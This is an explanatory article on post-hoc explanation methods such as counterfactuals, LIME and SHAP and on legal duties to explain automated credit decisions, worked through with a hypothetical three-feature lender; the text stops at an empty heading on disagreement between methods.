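# Post-hoc explanation methods and legal requirements for AI explainability

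## Explaining a model's decision, and who is entitled to an explanation

Post-hoc explanation methods explain a machine-learning model's output after the model is built. They work from outside the model without changing it, usually by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use models to help make decisions about people, and laws in Europe, the United States and elsewhere require some of these organisations to explain the results. The methods and the laws developed mostly separately. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that machine-learning researchers had mainly wanted explanations for debugging, while legal scholars wanted to see the logic of a decision to judge whether it was lawful, contest it and determine who was liable.

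### From features to a decision

A lender's model takes inputs that describe an applicant, called features, such as income, debts and length of credit history. It combines them into a score, often an estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. To turn the score into a decision, the lender sets a threshold, such as a 10% chance of default, and refuses everyone above it. Two lenders with the same model but different thresholds can treat the same applicant differently, so explaining the score may not explain the refusal.

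Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough that a person can follow the calculation from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a five-line scoring card for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. The card adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24 and another for two or more prior arrests, and subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. A table then converts the total into a probability, such as 50.0% for one point and 73.1% for two. An algorithm chose the lines and points from data, but a reader needs only addition to check the result.

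A single small decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, is interpretable too. Many working models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. The sum is unreadable even though each tree is readable, because an input such as income may appear at hundreds of branching points, each with its own cut-off, and its effect at each one depends on the answers further up that tree. A neural network is even harder to interpret, because it passes weighted sums of the inputs through layer after layer of further weighted sums. Wachter and colleagues built a deliberately small one to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and it still had 941 weights. Printing all of them would not show how much an exam result mattered for a particular student.

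People call a model a black box when it is too complex to understand, but also when its formula is secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin judges from the documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if the owner did. Disclosure would do very little to make an ensemble of a thousand decision trees interpretable.

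### Replacing the black box or explaining it

Rudin advises using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. She argues that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell which ones are wrong.

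This argument applies most strongly to surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complex one. It applies less to narrower statements, such as "With less debt you would have got the loan." That statement is incomplete, since it leaves out nearly everything about how the model works, but it can still be exactly true. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the application again with less debt.

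Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that a right to an explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, because post-hoc accounts are approximations with no guarantee of accuracy, but accepts that complex models tend to predict better. Rudin disputes this trade-off between interpretability and accuracy for structured data, meaning tables of features that each have a natural meaning. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. Rudin chose these cases as an advocate of interpretable models, and allows that some field may exist where only a black box will do. But a loan application is also structured data, so a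 lender who claims to need a black box should have to justify that claim, and one who keeps a black box has to attach an explanation to it.

### A lender with one rule

A hypothetical example shows what such an explanation contains. A lender considers three features and refuses anyone who has high debt and either a low income or a short credit history, or both. The eight possible combinations of features are equally common among its applicants. The lender could apply the same rule with a scorecard that assigns two points for high debt, one for low income and one for a short credit history, refusing anyone with three or more points.

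| Debt | Income | Credit history | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Short | 4 | Refuse (applicant A) |
| High | Low | Long | 3 | Refuse |
| High | Higher | Short | 3 | Refuse |
| High | Higher | Long | 2 | Approve |
| Low | Low | Short | 2 | Approve |
| Low | Low | Long | 1 | Approve |
| Low | Higher | Short | 1 | Approve |
| Low | Higher | Long | 0 | Approve |

The lender refuses three of the eight possible combinations. Applicant A has all three marks against them and is refused. Because the rule is visible here, anyone can check an explanation method's report against it. Nobody can do this by inspection with a real black box, and A cannot do it here either, because A has only the refusal letter.

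An explanation of this lender can be global or local. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, and here the rule itself is a complete one. A local explanation accounts for one output. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with loans. It is a global statement that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan, and a local statement that the lender turned down a particular application because of low income. A local statement may not apply to other cases. For example, low income helps to explain why this lender refused someone with high debt and a long credit history, but it plays no part in the refusal of someone with high debt, a short history and a good salary.

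The most common type of local explanation is the attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. In an example from Fresz and colleagues, a short time in employment counts most heavily against the applicant and an income of €75,000 counts most strongly in favour. LIME and SHAP, the best-known post-hoc methods, both produce attributions. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the person's data for which the model would have produced a different decision.

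### How a counterfactual explanation works

Wachter and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states which features change and what the new output would be, with all other features held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what Wachter and colleagues call, in a phrase borrowed from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

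To find it, a program holds the model fixed and varies the applicant. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the person's real data, $x'$ the altered data and $y'$ the output the person wants, the program solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term measures the gap between the model's output for the altered data and the output the person wants. The term $d(x,x')$ measures how far the altered data are from the real data. In practice, the program raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. Repeating the search from different random starting points can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

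A good deal depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring one law student's predicted grade down to the average. The student had a prior grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so the program could move them a long way at little cost. Once the researchers scaled each feature by its spread, the answer became a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. As a sensible first choice they recommend

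$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much feature $k$ usually varies. This formula tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes the result easier to put in a letter.

For applicant A, distance is the number of features that change. Lower debt alone takes A from four points to two, and the lender approves. Higher income or a longer credit history alone takes A only to three points, and the lender still refuses. Together, those two changes bring A down to two points and also reverse the decision, at a distance of two. A program that returns only the closest counterfactual will report only the debt. If A cannot pay down the debt but is about to start a better-paid job and has time to build up a credit history, the letter will omit the option A could use. Wachter and colleagues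 recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason.

They also warn, in discussing race, that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged does not show that the feature was irrelevant. The same is true of any feature. A's debt counterfactual does not include income, yet the lender would approve someone with A's debt, a long history and a higher income, and refuse the same person with a low income. A counterfactual also describes only the current model, so it may not hold for the model the lender uses next year.

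Attributions and counterfactuals can appear to disagree. An attribution method could fairly assign part of A's refusal to low income, even though a higher income alone would not change the decision. Someone who reads that attribution as advice might find a better job, apply again and be refused again.

### Three recipients

Wachter and colleagues suggest that an explanation might help the person affected by a decision to understand it, contest it, or change something to get a better one next time. The law also provides for organisations that use someone else's system and for the authority that supervises the system's maker.

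A person affected by a model's decision has a legal claim to reasons. In the EU, the claim rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and *Article 86* of the AI Act; in the United States, it rests on Regulation B, which governs lenders. The requirements differ. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had turned away after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors they actually considered or scored. They do not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could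 therefore accurately cite an applicant's level of debt without indicating how much less debt would have been enough.

The organisation that uses a system, which the AI Act calls the deployer, is entitled to information from the system's maker, the provider. *Article 13* in the European Commission's text of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover, among other things, its accuracy and known risks. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as a high-risk use, and the duty will apply to it from 2 December 2027 under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. A loan officer reviewing A's file needs to know what a score of four means, how often the system is wrong and for which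 applicants.

The regulator is entitled to technical documentation. *Article 11* in the European Commission's text requires a high-risk system to have this documentation before it reaches the market, with enough information for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that check products against EU rules) to assess whether the system complies with the Act. Many developers already publish a less detailed document, the model card, which describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits in a standard format. An inspector reading either document learns about the system as a whole, and A's refusal is only one of its thousands of decisions.

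Suppose the lender's software attaches the closest counterfactual to every refusal. A learns that lower debt would have been enough for approval. The loan officer learns the same about one file but nothing about the error rate. An inspector could use A's letter to work out the lender's decision for two of the eight combinations. The full rule would be far more useful to the inspector, but a lender whose model has a thousand trees has no such rule to hand over. Fresz and colleagues compared what company law, data protection law, product safety law and product liability law require of explanations, mainly in Europe. They concluded that each field requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them, least of all a guarantee that the explanation is correct. They doubt that counterfactuals are enough even for the affected person, and suggest providing attributions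 as well. Can one technical output, even a correct one, serve the applicant, the lender and the regulator, or does each duty require its own evidence?

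## What LIME and SHAP compute

An attribution for applicant A is a list of three numbers, one each for income, debt and credit history. LIME and SHAP both compute these numbers by altering A's file, running the altered versions through the model and recording how the output changes. They differ in which altered versions they include and how much weight they give each one. This difference alone can produce different numbers for the same applicant and the same model.

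The lender's output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, so a positive number means a push towards refusal. A's numbers are listed in the order income, debt, history.

### LIME fits a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME assumes that a model too complicated to describe as a whole behaves simply near any one case. It fits a weighted sum of features to the model's behaviour near that case, and the weights are the attribution.

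The program first perturbs the case by describing it as a row of ones and repeatedly switching a random selection of them to zero. A zero removes a word from a text or greys out a patch of similar pixels in an image. Removing someone's income from a loan application has a less obvious meaning, but the example lender recognises only two levels of each feature, so a zero can stand for the other level.

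Next, the program runs every altered version through the model and records the output. It then weights the versions by how close they are to the original, so that distant ones count for little. Finally, it fits a weighted sum that uses only a few features. As a formula, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

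Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the case, and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models. Both $z$ and $z'$ represent an altered version of the case, $z$ in the black box's features and $z'$ in ones and zeros. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$. That weight shrinks as the distance $D$ grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$.

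The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues forbid any surrogate with more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so the program selects $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then calculates their weights by least squares. With 5,000 altered versions, explaining one output of a thousand-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

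LIME can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy score does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts it had not been trained on. For one post, LIME assigned weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

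### Applicant A under LIME

With only eight possible combinations of features, there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is

$$g=-0.25+0.25\,(\text{low income})+0.75\,(\text{high debt})+0.25\,(\text{short history})$$

The weights are easy to check. The lender refuses two of the four low-income combinations and one of the four higher-income ones, a difference of 0.25. It refuses three of the four high-debt combinations and none of the others, a difference of 0.75. (This shortcut works because the combinations are balanced, so every income level appears equally often with every level of debt and history.)

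The R-squared of this fit, the share of the variation in the lender's decisions that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.73. The surrogate cannot reproduce the rest because low income counts against an applicant only in combination with high debt, while a weighted sum has to add the same amount for low income whatever the debt. As a result, it gives 0.5 to an applicant whose only problem is high debt, although the lender approves that person, and −0.25 to an applicant with no problems. Anchors avoid this difficulty by reporting an if-then rule instead of weights.

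If the program uses only A and the three combinations that differ from A in a single feature, the feature weights become 0, 1, 0, because the lender approves only the combination with lower debt. Most uses of LIME will fall between these extremes. If each changed feature cuts a combination's weight to a third, which corresponds to a width $\sigma$ of about 0.95, the feature weights are 0.19, 0.94, 0.19.

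| Combinations in the fit | Income | Debt | History | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| All eight, a third of the weight for each changed feature | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| A and the three nearest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

All of these rows are correct. The first describes, roughly, how the features matter across all combinations, and the last describes what happens when one thing about A changes. Someone in A's position who wants to know whether a pay rise would be enough needs the last row, but that row would mislead someone who wants to know whether income plays any part in the lender's decisions. A developer chooses the neighbourhood or keeps the software's default, and nothing in the lender's model determines which one is right.

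R-squared does not help in choosing the neighbourhood. It is highest for the narrowest one, where the surrogate has four adjustable numbers (three weights and a starting value) and only four cases to match, so a close fit is almost guaranteed. One step further out, the surrogate predicts a refusal for the applicant with high debt, a good income and a long history, whom the lender approves. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the altered versions, which is worth doing but measures faithfulness only within the chosen neighbourhood.

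The limit on the number of features also affects the explanation. With $K=1$ and all eight combinations, LIME reports only the debt, still with a weight of 0.75, and the R-squared drops to 0.60. LIME omits income and history because it can include only one feature.

### SHAP divides up a gap

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a starting value and one number for each feature. The paper's own method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), bases those numbers on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part.

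The difficulty in dividing them is that what one person adds can depend on who is already there. Low income adds nothing to A's refusal if the lender already knows about the high debt and the short history, but it adds something if the lender knows only about the debt. Shapley's solution is to let the participants join one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. With features as the participants, feature $i$ receives

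$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features that joined before $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds when it joins $S$.

The value function $v(S)$ is the output to expect from the model when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so a program has to fill the gaps with something. It takes the missing values from a baseline, a set of reference cases, runs the model on each of the resulting combinations and averages the outputs. With all eight of the lender's combinations as the baseline, the value function for A looks like this:

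| A's features that are known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.75 |
| History | 0.5 |
| Income and debt | 1 |
| Income and history | 0.5 |
| Debt and history | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

The first row is the share of all combinations that the lender refuses, three out of eight. Knowing that A's income is low raises the share to 0.5, since the lender refuses two of the four low-income combinations. Knowing A's debt as well raises it to 1, since the lender refuses every combination with A's income and debt.

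For income, the formula has four terms. Income comes first in a third of the orders, directly after debt in a sixth, directly after history in another sixth, and last in the remaining third:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13(0.5-0.375)+\tfrac16(1-0.75)+\tfrac16(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac13(1-1)=0.083$$

The same calculation gives 0.458 for debt and 0.083 for history. Together with income's 0.083, these add up to 0.625, the gap between A's output of 1 and the average output of 0.375. The last term for income is zero because a higher income alone would not change A's decision, so income's 0.083 comes entirely from orders in which A's debt or history is still unknown.

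### What makes the Shapley formula special

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. Efficiency requires the numbers to add up to the whole gap. Symmetry requires two features that always contribute equally to get equal numbers, as A's income and history do. The dummy condition gives zero to a feature that never changes the value function. Additivity requires each participant's values to add up when two games are added together. This is useful for tree ensembles, because the SHAP values for a sum of a thousand trees are the sums of the values for the individual trees.

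Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties of their own. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that absent features get an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features.

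An earlier method for explaining tree models lacked consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed this with two small models of disease risk. In the first, risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and zero otherwise. The second adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the older method gives the cough 40 points in the first model but only 25 in the second, although the cough matters more there. This happens because the method considers only the order in which the tree tests the symptoms. SHAP gives the cough 30 points in the first model and 35 in the second. The researchers also asked 34 people to divide between the two symptoms the 60 points by which the patient's risk in the first model exceeds the average of 20. The most common answer was an equal split.

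*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that the uniqueness proof should count for less than its popularity suggests. Without additivity, other ways of dividing the gap between the model's output and its average output would also qualify, and Kumar et al. see little reason to require additivity for models that are not sums. In their example, a model multiplies together features that are independent and each average zero. SHAP then gives every feature the same number, whatever its value. If a person's two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the model's output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

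An equal split is defensible here, since neither feature produces anything without the other. But readers can learn very little from it about how the model's output would change if one of them changed. The proof also takes the value function as given. It establishes how to divide a gap, but not which gap to divide or what to substitute for missing features.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of groups in the formula doubles with every feature, so thirty features make more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces LIME's closeness weights with

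$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number that keep the applicant's own values. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all combinations with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values.

The weight is infinite when none or all of the features keep the applicant's values, so the surrogate must match the baseline average when none do and the applicant's actual output when all do. LIME doesn't require these matches. For example, the middle fit in the LIME table gives A an output of 1.03, while the lender's output is 1.

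Between the two ends, SHAP's weights are quite unlike LIME's. With ten features, a combination that keeps either nine of the applicant's values or only one has a weight of 0.1, while a combination that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME would give almost no weight to a combination that keeps only one value, because it is so far from the applicant. SHAP is local in the sense that it explains a single output, but it describes the whole distance between the baseline and the applicant rather than the applicant's immediate surroundings.

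In practice KernelSHAP runs on a sample of the combinations, so its values contain some noise, and a program has to check that they have converged. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper, uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly.

To find $v(S)$ for one tree, a program starts at the top. At a split on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every group would again take exponentially long. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once for all the groups together, tracking the proportion of them that would reach each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each group size because the Shapley formula weights groups by size.

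The amount of computation falls from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the maximum number of leaves (end points) in any tree and $D$ the maximum depth. Explaining one output of a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the attributions for a single dataset of kidney patients.

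A lender whose model is a tree ensemble can therefore attach exact SHAP values to every decision with almost no extra computation. Exact values have no sampling noise, but they still depend on the choices of baseline and value function, which can change them far more than sampling noise does.

### Compared with whom?

A's values of 0.083, 0.458 and 0.083 account for the difference between A's output of 1 and the average of 0.375. But no applicant has an output of 0.375, because the lender either refuses or approves. Kumar and colleagues point out that an average like this may not correspond to any possible outcome, so it is an odd basis for comparison. A refused applicant more naturally wants to know how they differed from those the lender approved.

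With the five approved combinations as the baseline, the starting value is 0, which leaves a gap of 1 to divide among the features. A's values become 0.133, 0.733 and 0.133. They are larger, but each feature's share of the total is unchanged. Switching between these two baselines changes only the scale because they differ only in the refused combinations, which add nothing to any of A's values. The shares do change when A is compared with approved applicants one at a time.

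| Baseline | Income | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 0.083 | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.625 |
| The five approved combinations | 0.133 | 0.733 | 0.133 | 1 |
| Approved: low debt, higher income, long history | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Approved: low debt, low income, short history | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approved: high debt, higher income, long history | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

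In the last row, debt has an attribution of zero. The lender approved the comparison applicant despite debts as high as A's, so debt cannot explain why the two got different decisions. The whole attribution is split between income and history. In the row above, debt was the main reason for A's refusal, even though the model, the method and the applicant being explained are the same in both rows.

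*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends choosing the reference cases deliberately, to fit the intended comparison. SHAP values for a group of references are the average of the values for each one. The second row of the table, for instance, is the average over all five approved combinations, including the one that gives debt a SHAP value of zero. The average alone does not show how much the individual comparisons differ.

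No baseline is neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offer a natural reference point, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attribution. For a loan applicant, for example, zero debt is far better than average and zero income is far worse. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with real applicants who passed, which is sensible for a lender that must state its reasons. It tries two ways of selecting the comparison applicants and acknowledges that neither follows from Shapley's rule.

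That paper also chooses to group related features into blocks before dividing the credit. A block's value can differ from the sum of its members' separate values. If A's income and history form one block, the block gets 0.188 and debt gets 0.438, although the separate values for income and history add up to only 0.167. Grouping also hides detail, since a high value for a block about credit cards does not show whether the problem was a large balance or a low limit.

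Then there is the question of which output to explain. The lender could attribute A's points instead of the decision. The points are a plain weighted sum, and for a weighted sum with independent features SHAP reduces to each feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mathrm{E}[x_j])$$

A has four points and the average is two. Of this two-point difference, low income accounts for 0.5 points, high debt for 1 and short history for 0.5. Debt therefore counts for twice as much as income in the points, compared with five and a half times as much in the decision. A letter based on the points and a letter based on the refusal would both be accurate, but the first would make income look considerably more important.

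### When features go together

In the example, the lender's three features are independent, so knowing an applicant's debt doesn't help predict their income. Real features are rarely independent. People with long credit histories tend to be older, and people with high incomes can borrow more. Because of this, there are two ways to fill in a missing feature, and experts have argued over them for years.

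The interventional value function ignores the connection. It keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the missing ones from the baseline as if they were unrelated. The conditional value function draws the missing ones only from people who resemble the applicant in the known features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

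Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones. The two functions are equal when features are independent, as they are when all eight combinations form the baseline, so both give the same values for A.

Suppose the lender also records each applicant's district. The model ignores it, but everyone with high debt lives in the north and everyone with low debt lives in the south. The interventional function gives A's district a value of zero and leaves the other values unchanged. Under the conditional function, learning that A lives in the north reveals that A has high debt, so the expected output rises as much as it would from learning A's debt directly. Debt and district get 0.219 each, while income and history each rise slightly, from 0.083 to 0.094.

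Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this kind of result a plain error. In their simpler example, a model returns its first feature and ignores the second, and the two features are always equal in the data. When both equal 1, the conditional function attributes 0.25 to each, while the interventional function attributes 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. They argue that changing one input without changing the others is the right experiment if the aim is to explain what an algorithm does with its inputs.

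Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function and used the interventional one only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was correct and that attempts to improve on it made SHAP worse. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) observe in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the interventional version is now the common one. TreeSHAP can compute either, so two people can run it correctly on the same model and get different numbers.

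The interventional function mixes one person's features with another's, so it can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it still goes into the average. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the interventional and conditional functions as a catch-22. The interventional function depends on how the model behaves on impossible cases, while the conditional one needs a second model of how all the features relate to each other and also depends on which features someone decides to include. In the lender example, adding district, which the model ignores, changed the numbers for income and history.

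Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each function suits a different purpose. They tested both on a model that predicts default on loans from LendingClub, an online lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

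This test favoured the interventional function from the start. The model was a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum on the scale used in the test. Setting a feature to its average changes that sum by exactly the feature's interventional value. The result therefore confirms that the interventional values describe the model, but it is not independent evidence that they lead to better advice for applicants.

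In their second experiment, the researchers simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then looked for those genes in the attributions of a model trained on the data. The conditional ranking found more of them. The model had picked some genes and dropped others that carried nearly the same information, and the conditional function gave the dropped genes some credit. A biologist looking for genes to study would want this, but a refused loan applicant would not, because the lender's decision depends only on the features its model uses.

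There is therefore a stronger case for using the interventional function to explain a decision to the person it affects. The conditional function is still useful in an investigation. If a lender removes a sensitive feature such as ethnicity from its model, conditional values can still attribute part of a prediction to it, which suggests that other features may be acting as proxies. Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks, such as examining correlations, can also reveal this.

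### Reading the numbers

A's income value of 0.083 means that learning about the low income raises the expected output by 0.083 compared with the chosen baseline, averaged over all the orders in which A's features could become known. People are likely to read more than this into the value.

People may mistake a SHAP attribution for a cause in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the algorithm, and SHAP concerns only the entered values. The word "interventional" can cause confusion because the intervention is on the algorithm's inputs. In a health example from Chen and colleagues, a simple model of the risk of dying within five years treated higher blood pressure as lowering the risk. The attributions correctly reflected how the model behaved, but they were not a reason for anyone to raise their blood pressure. *Causal Shapley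 Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for how features influence one another in reality. Its user must supply that causal knowledge, which a lender may not have.

The numbers also do not show how much a feature would have to change to reverse the decision, or whether changing it would help at all. A second applicant has the same high debt and low income as A but a long credit history, and the lender refuses this person too. With all eight combinations as the baseline, the second applicant's values are 0.292 for income, 0.417 for debt and −0.083 for credit history. A higher income alone would reverse the decision for this applicant but not for A. Their income values differ, 0.292 against 0.083 for A, but there is no cut-off above which a feature becomes decisive. Both income values are positive and smaller than the same applicant's value for debt.

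Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a SHAP value could mislead someone trying to raise their score. A model with one feature, $x$, scores people as $2-(x-1)^2$, and the average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ has the highest possible score, 2, so SHAP assigns their feature a value of 2. Since their $x$ is above average and its contribution is strongly positive, they might well decide to increase it further, which would lower their score.

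Comparing several people's values can mislead in the same way. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees a negative SHAP value for age for a 43-year-old patient and a value of zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would rate the younger patient's risk higher at an older age. This does not follow, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of all the patient's other features. The inference is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature's contribution does not depend on the others. The lender's rule is not additive, so high debt gets a value of 0.458 for A but 0.208 for the approved applicant with the same debt, a higher income and a long history.

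Finally, an attribution does not show whether the decision was right. SHAP divides up whatever output the model produces, and the numbers add up whether or not that output is correct. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. If a clerk had copied someone else's debts into A's file, SHAP would still assign 0.458 to high debt, because the model received high debt as an input.

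## Whether an attribution is true of the model

Checking the arithmetic is not enough to judge an attribution, because a correctly computed SHAP value for A's income can still mislead someone who takes it as advice.

### Faithful, stable and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from completeness, which means giving enough detail about the model's variables to show how it reached its output. "Your debt counted against you" is a faithful but very incomplete account of A's refusal. An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method or changes the case slightly. It is plausible if it makes sense to a reader.

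A plausible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. When LIME was used to explain a classifier of posts about religion, it gave weight to the word "Posting". This looked absurd, but the classifier was using that word. An explanation that highlighted theological terms would have looked much better but been false. If a lending model has learned something foolish, a loan officer who judges explanations by whether they sound like sensible lending will tend to prefer the false ones.

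### Tests of faithfulness

A common deletion test replaces the highest-ranked features with neutral values and checks whether the output changes more than it does for low-ranked ones. An insertion test starts from a neutral file and adds the person's features in ranked order. The two tests can give different impressions of the same ranking. SHAP ranks debt first for A, and deleting the high debt alone reverses the refusal. But if the tester starts with an applicant who has no marks against them and inserts A's high debt, the lender still approves until the tester also adds low income or a short history. High debt is necessary for a refusal but not sufficient, and a single ranking cannot show both facts.

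Like interventional SHAP, deletion and insertion tests can create impossible applicants. They also give better scores to any method that fills in missing features the way the test does, as in the LendingClub experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Another test removes the top-ranked features, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often need explanations of models they cannot retrain. Retraining also produces a different model. If everyone with high debt lives in the north, a lender that removes debt and retrains will get a model that uses the district instead. Accuracy will hardly change, so debt will wrongly appear unimportant to the original model.

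Researchers can avoid these problems by testing methods on models whose workings they know. Krishna and colleagues point out that the right answer is rarely available for a real black box. A method that passes on a simple model with a known answer may still fail on a model complicated enough to need explaining. Without a known answer, researchers can only compare different methods with each other or run the same method again.

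### Disagreement between methods

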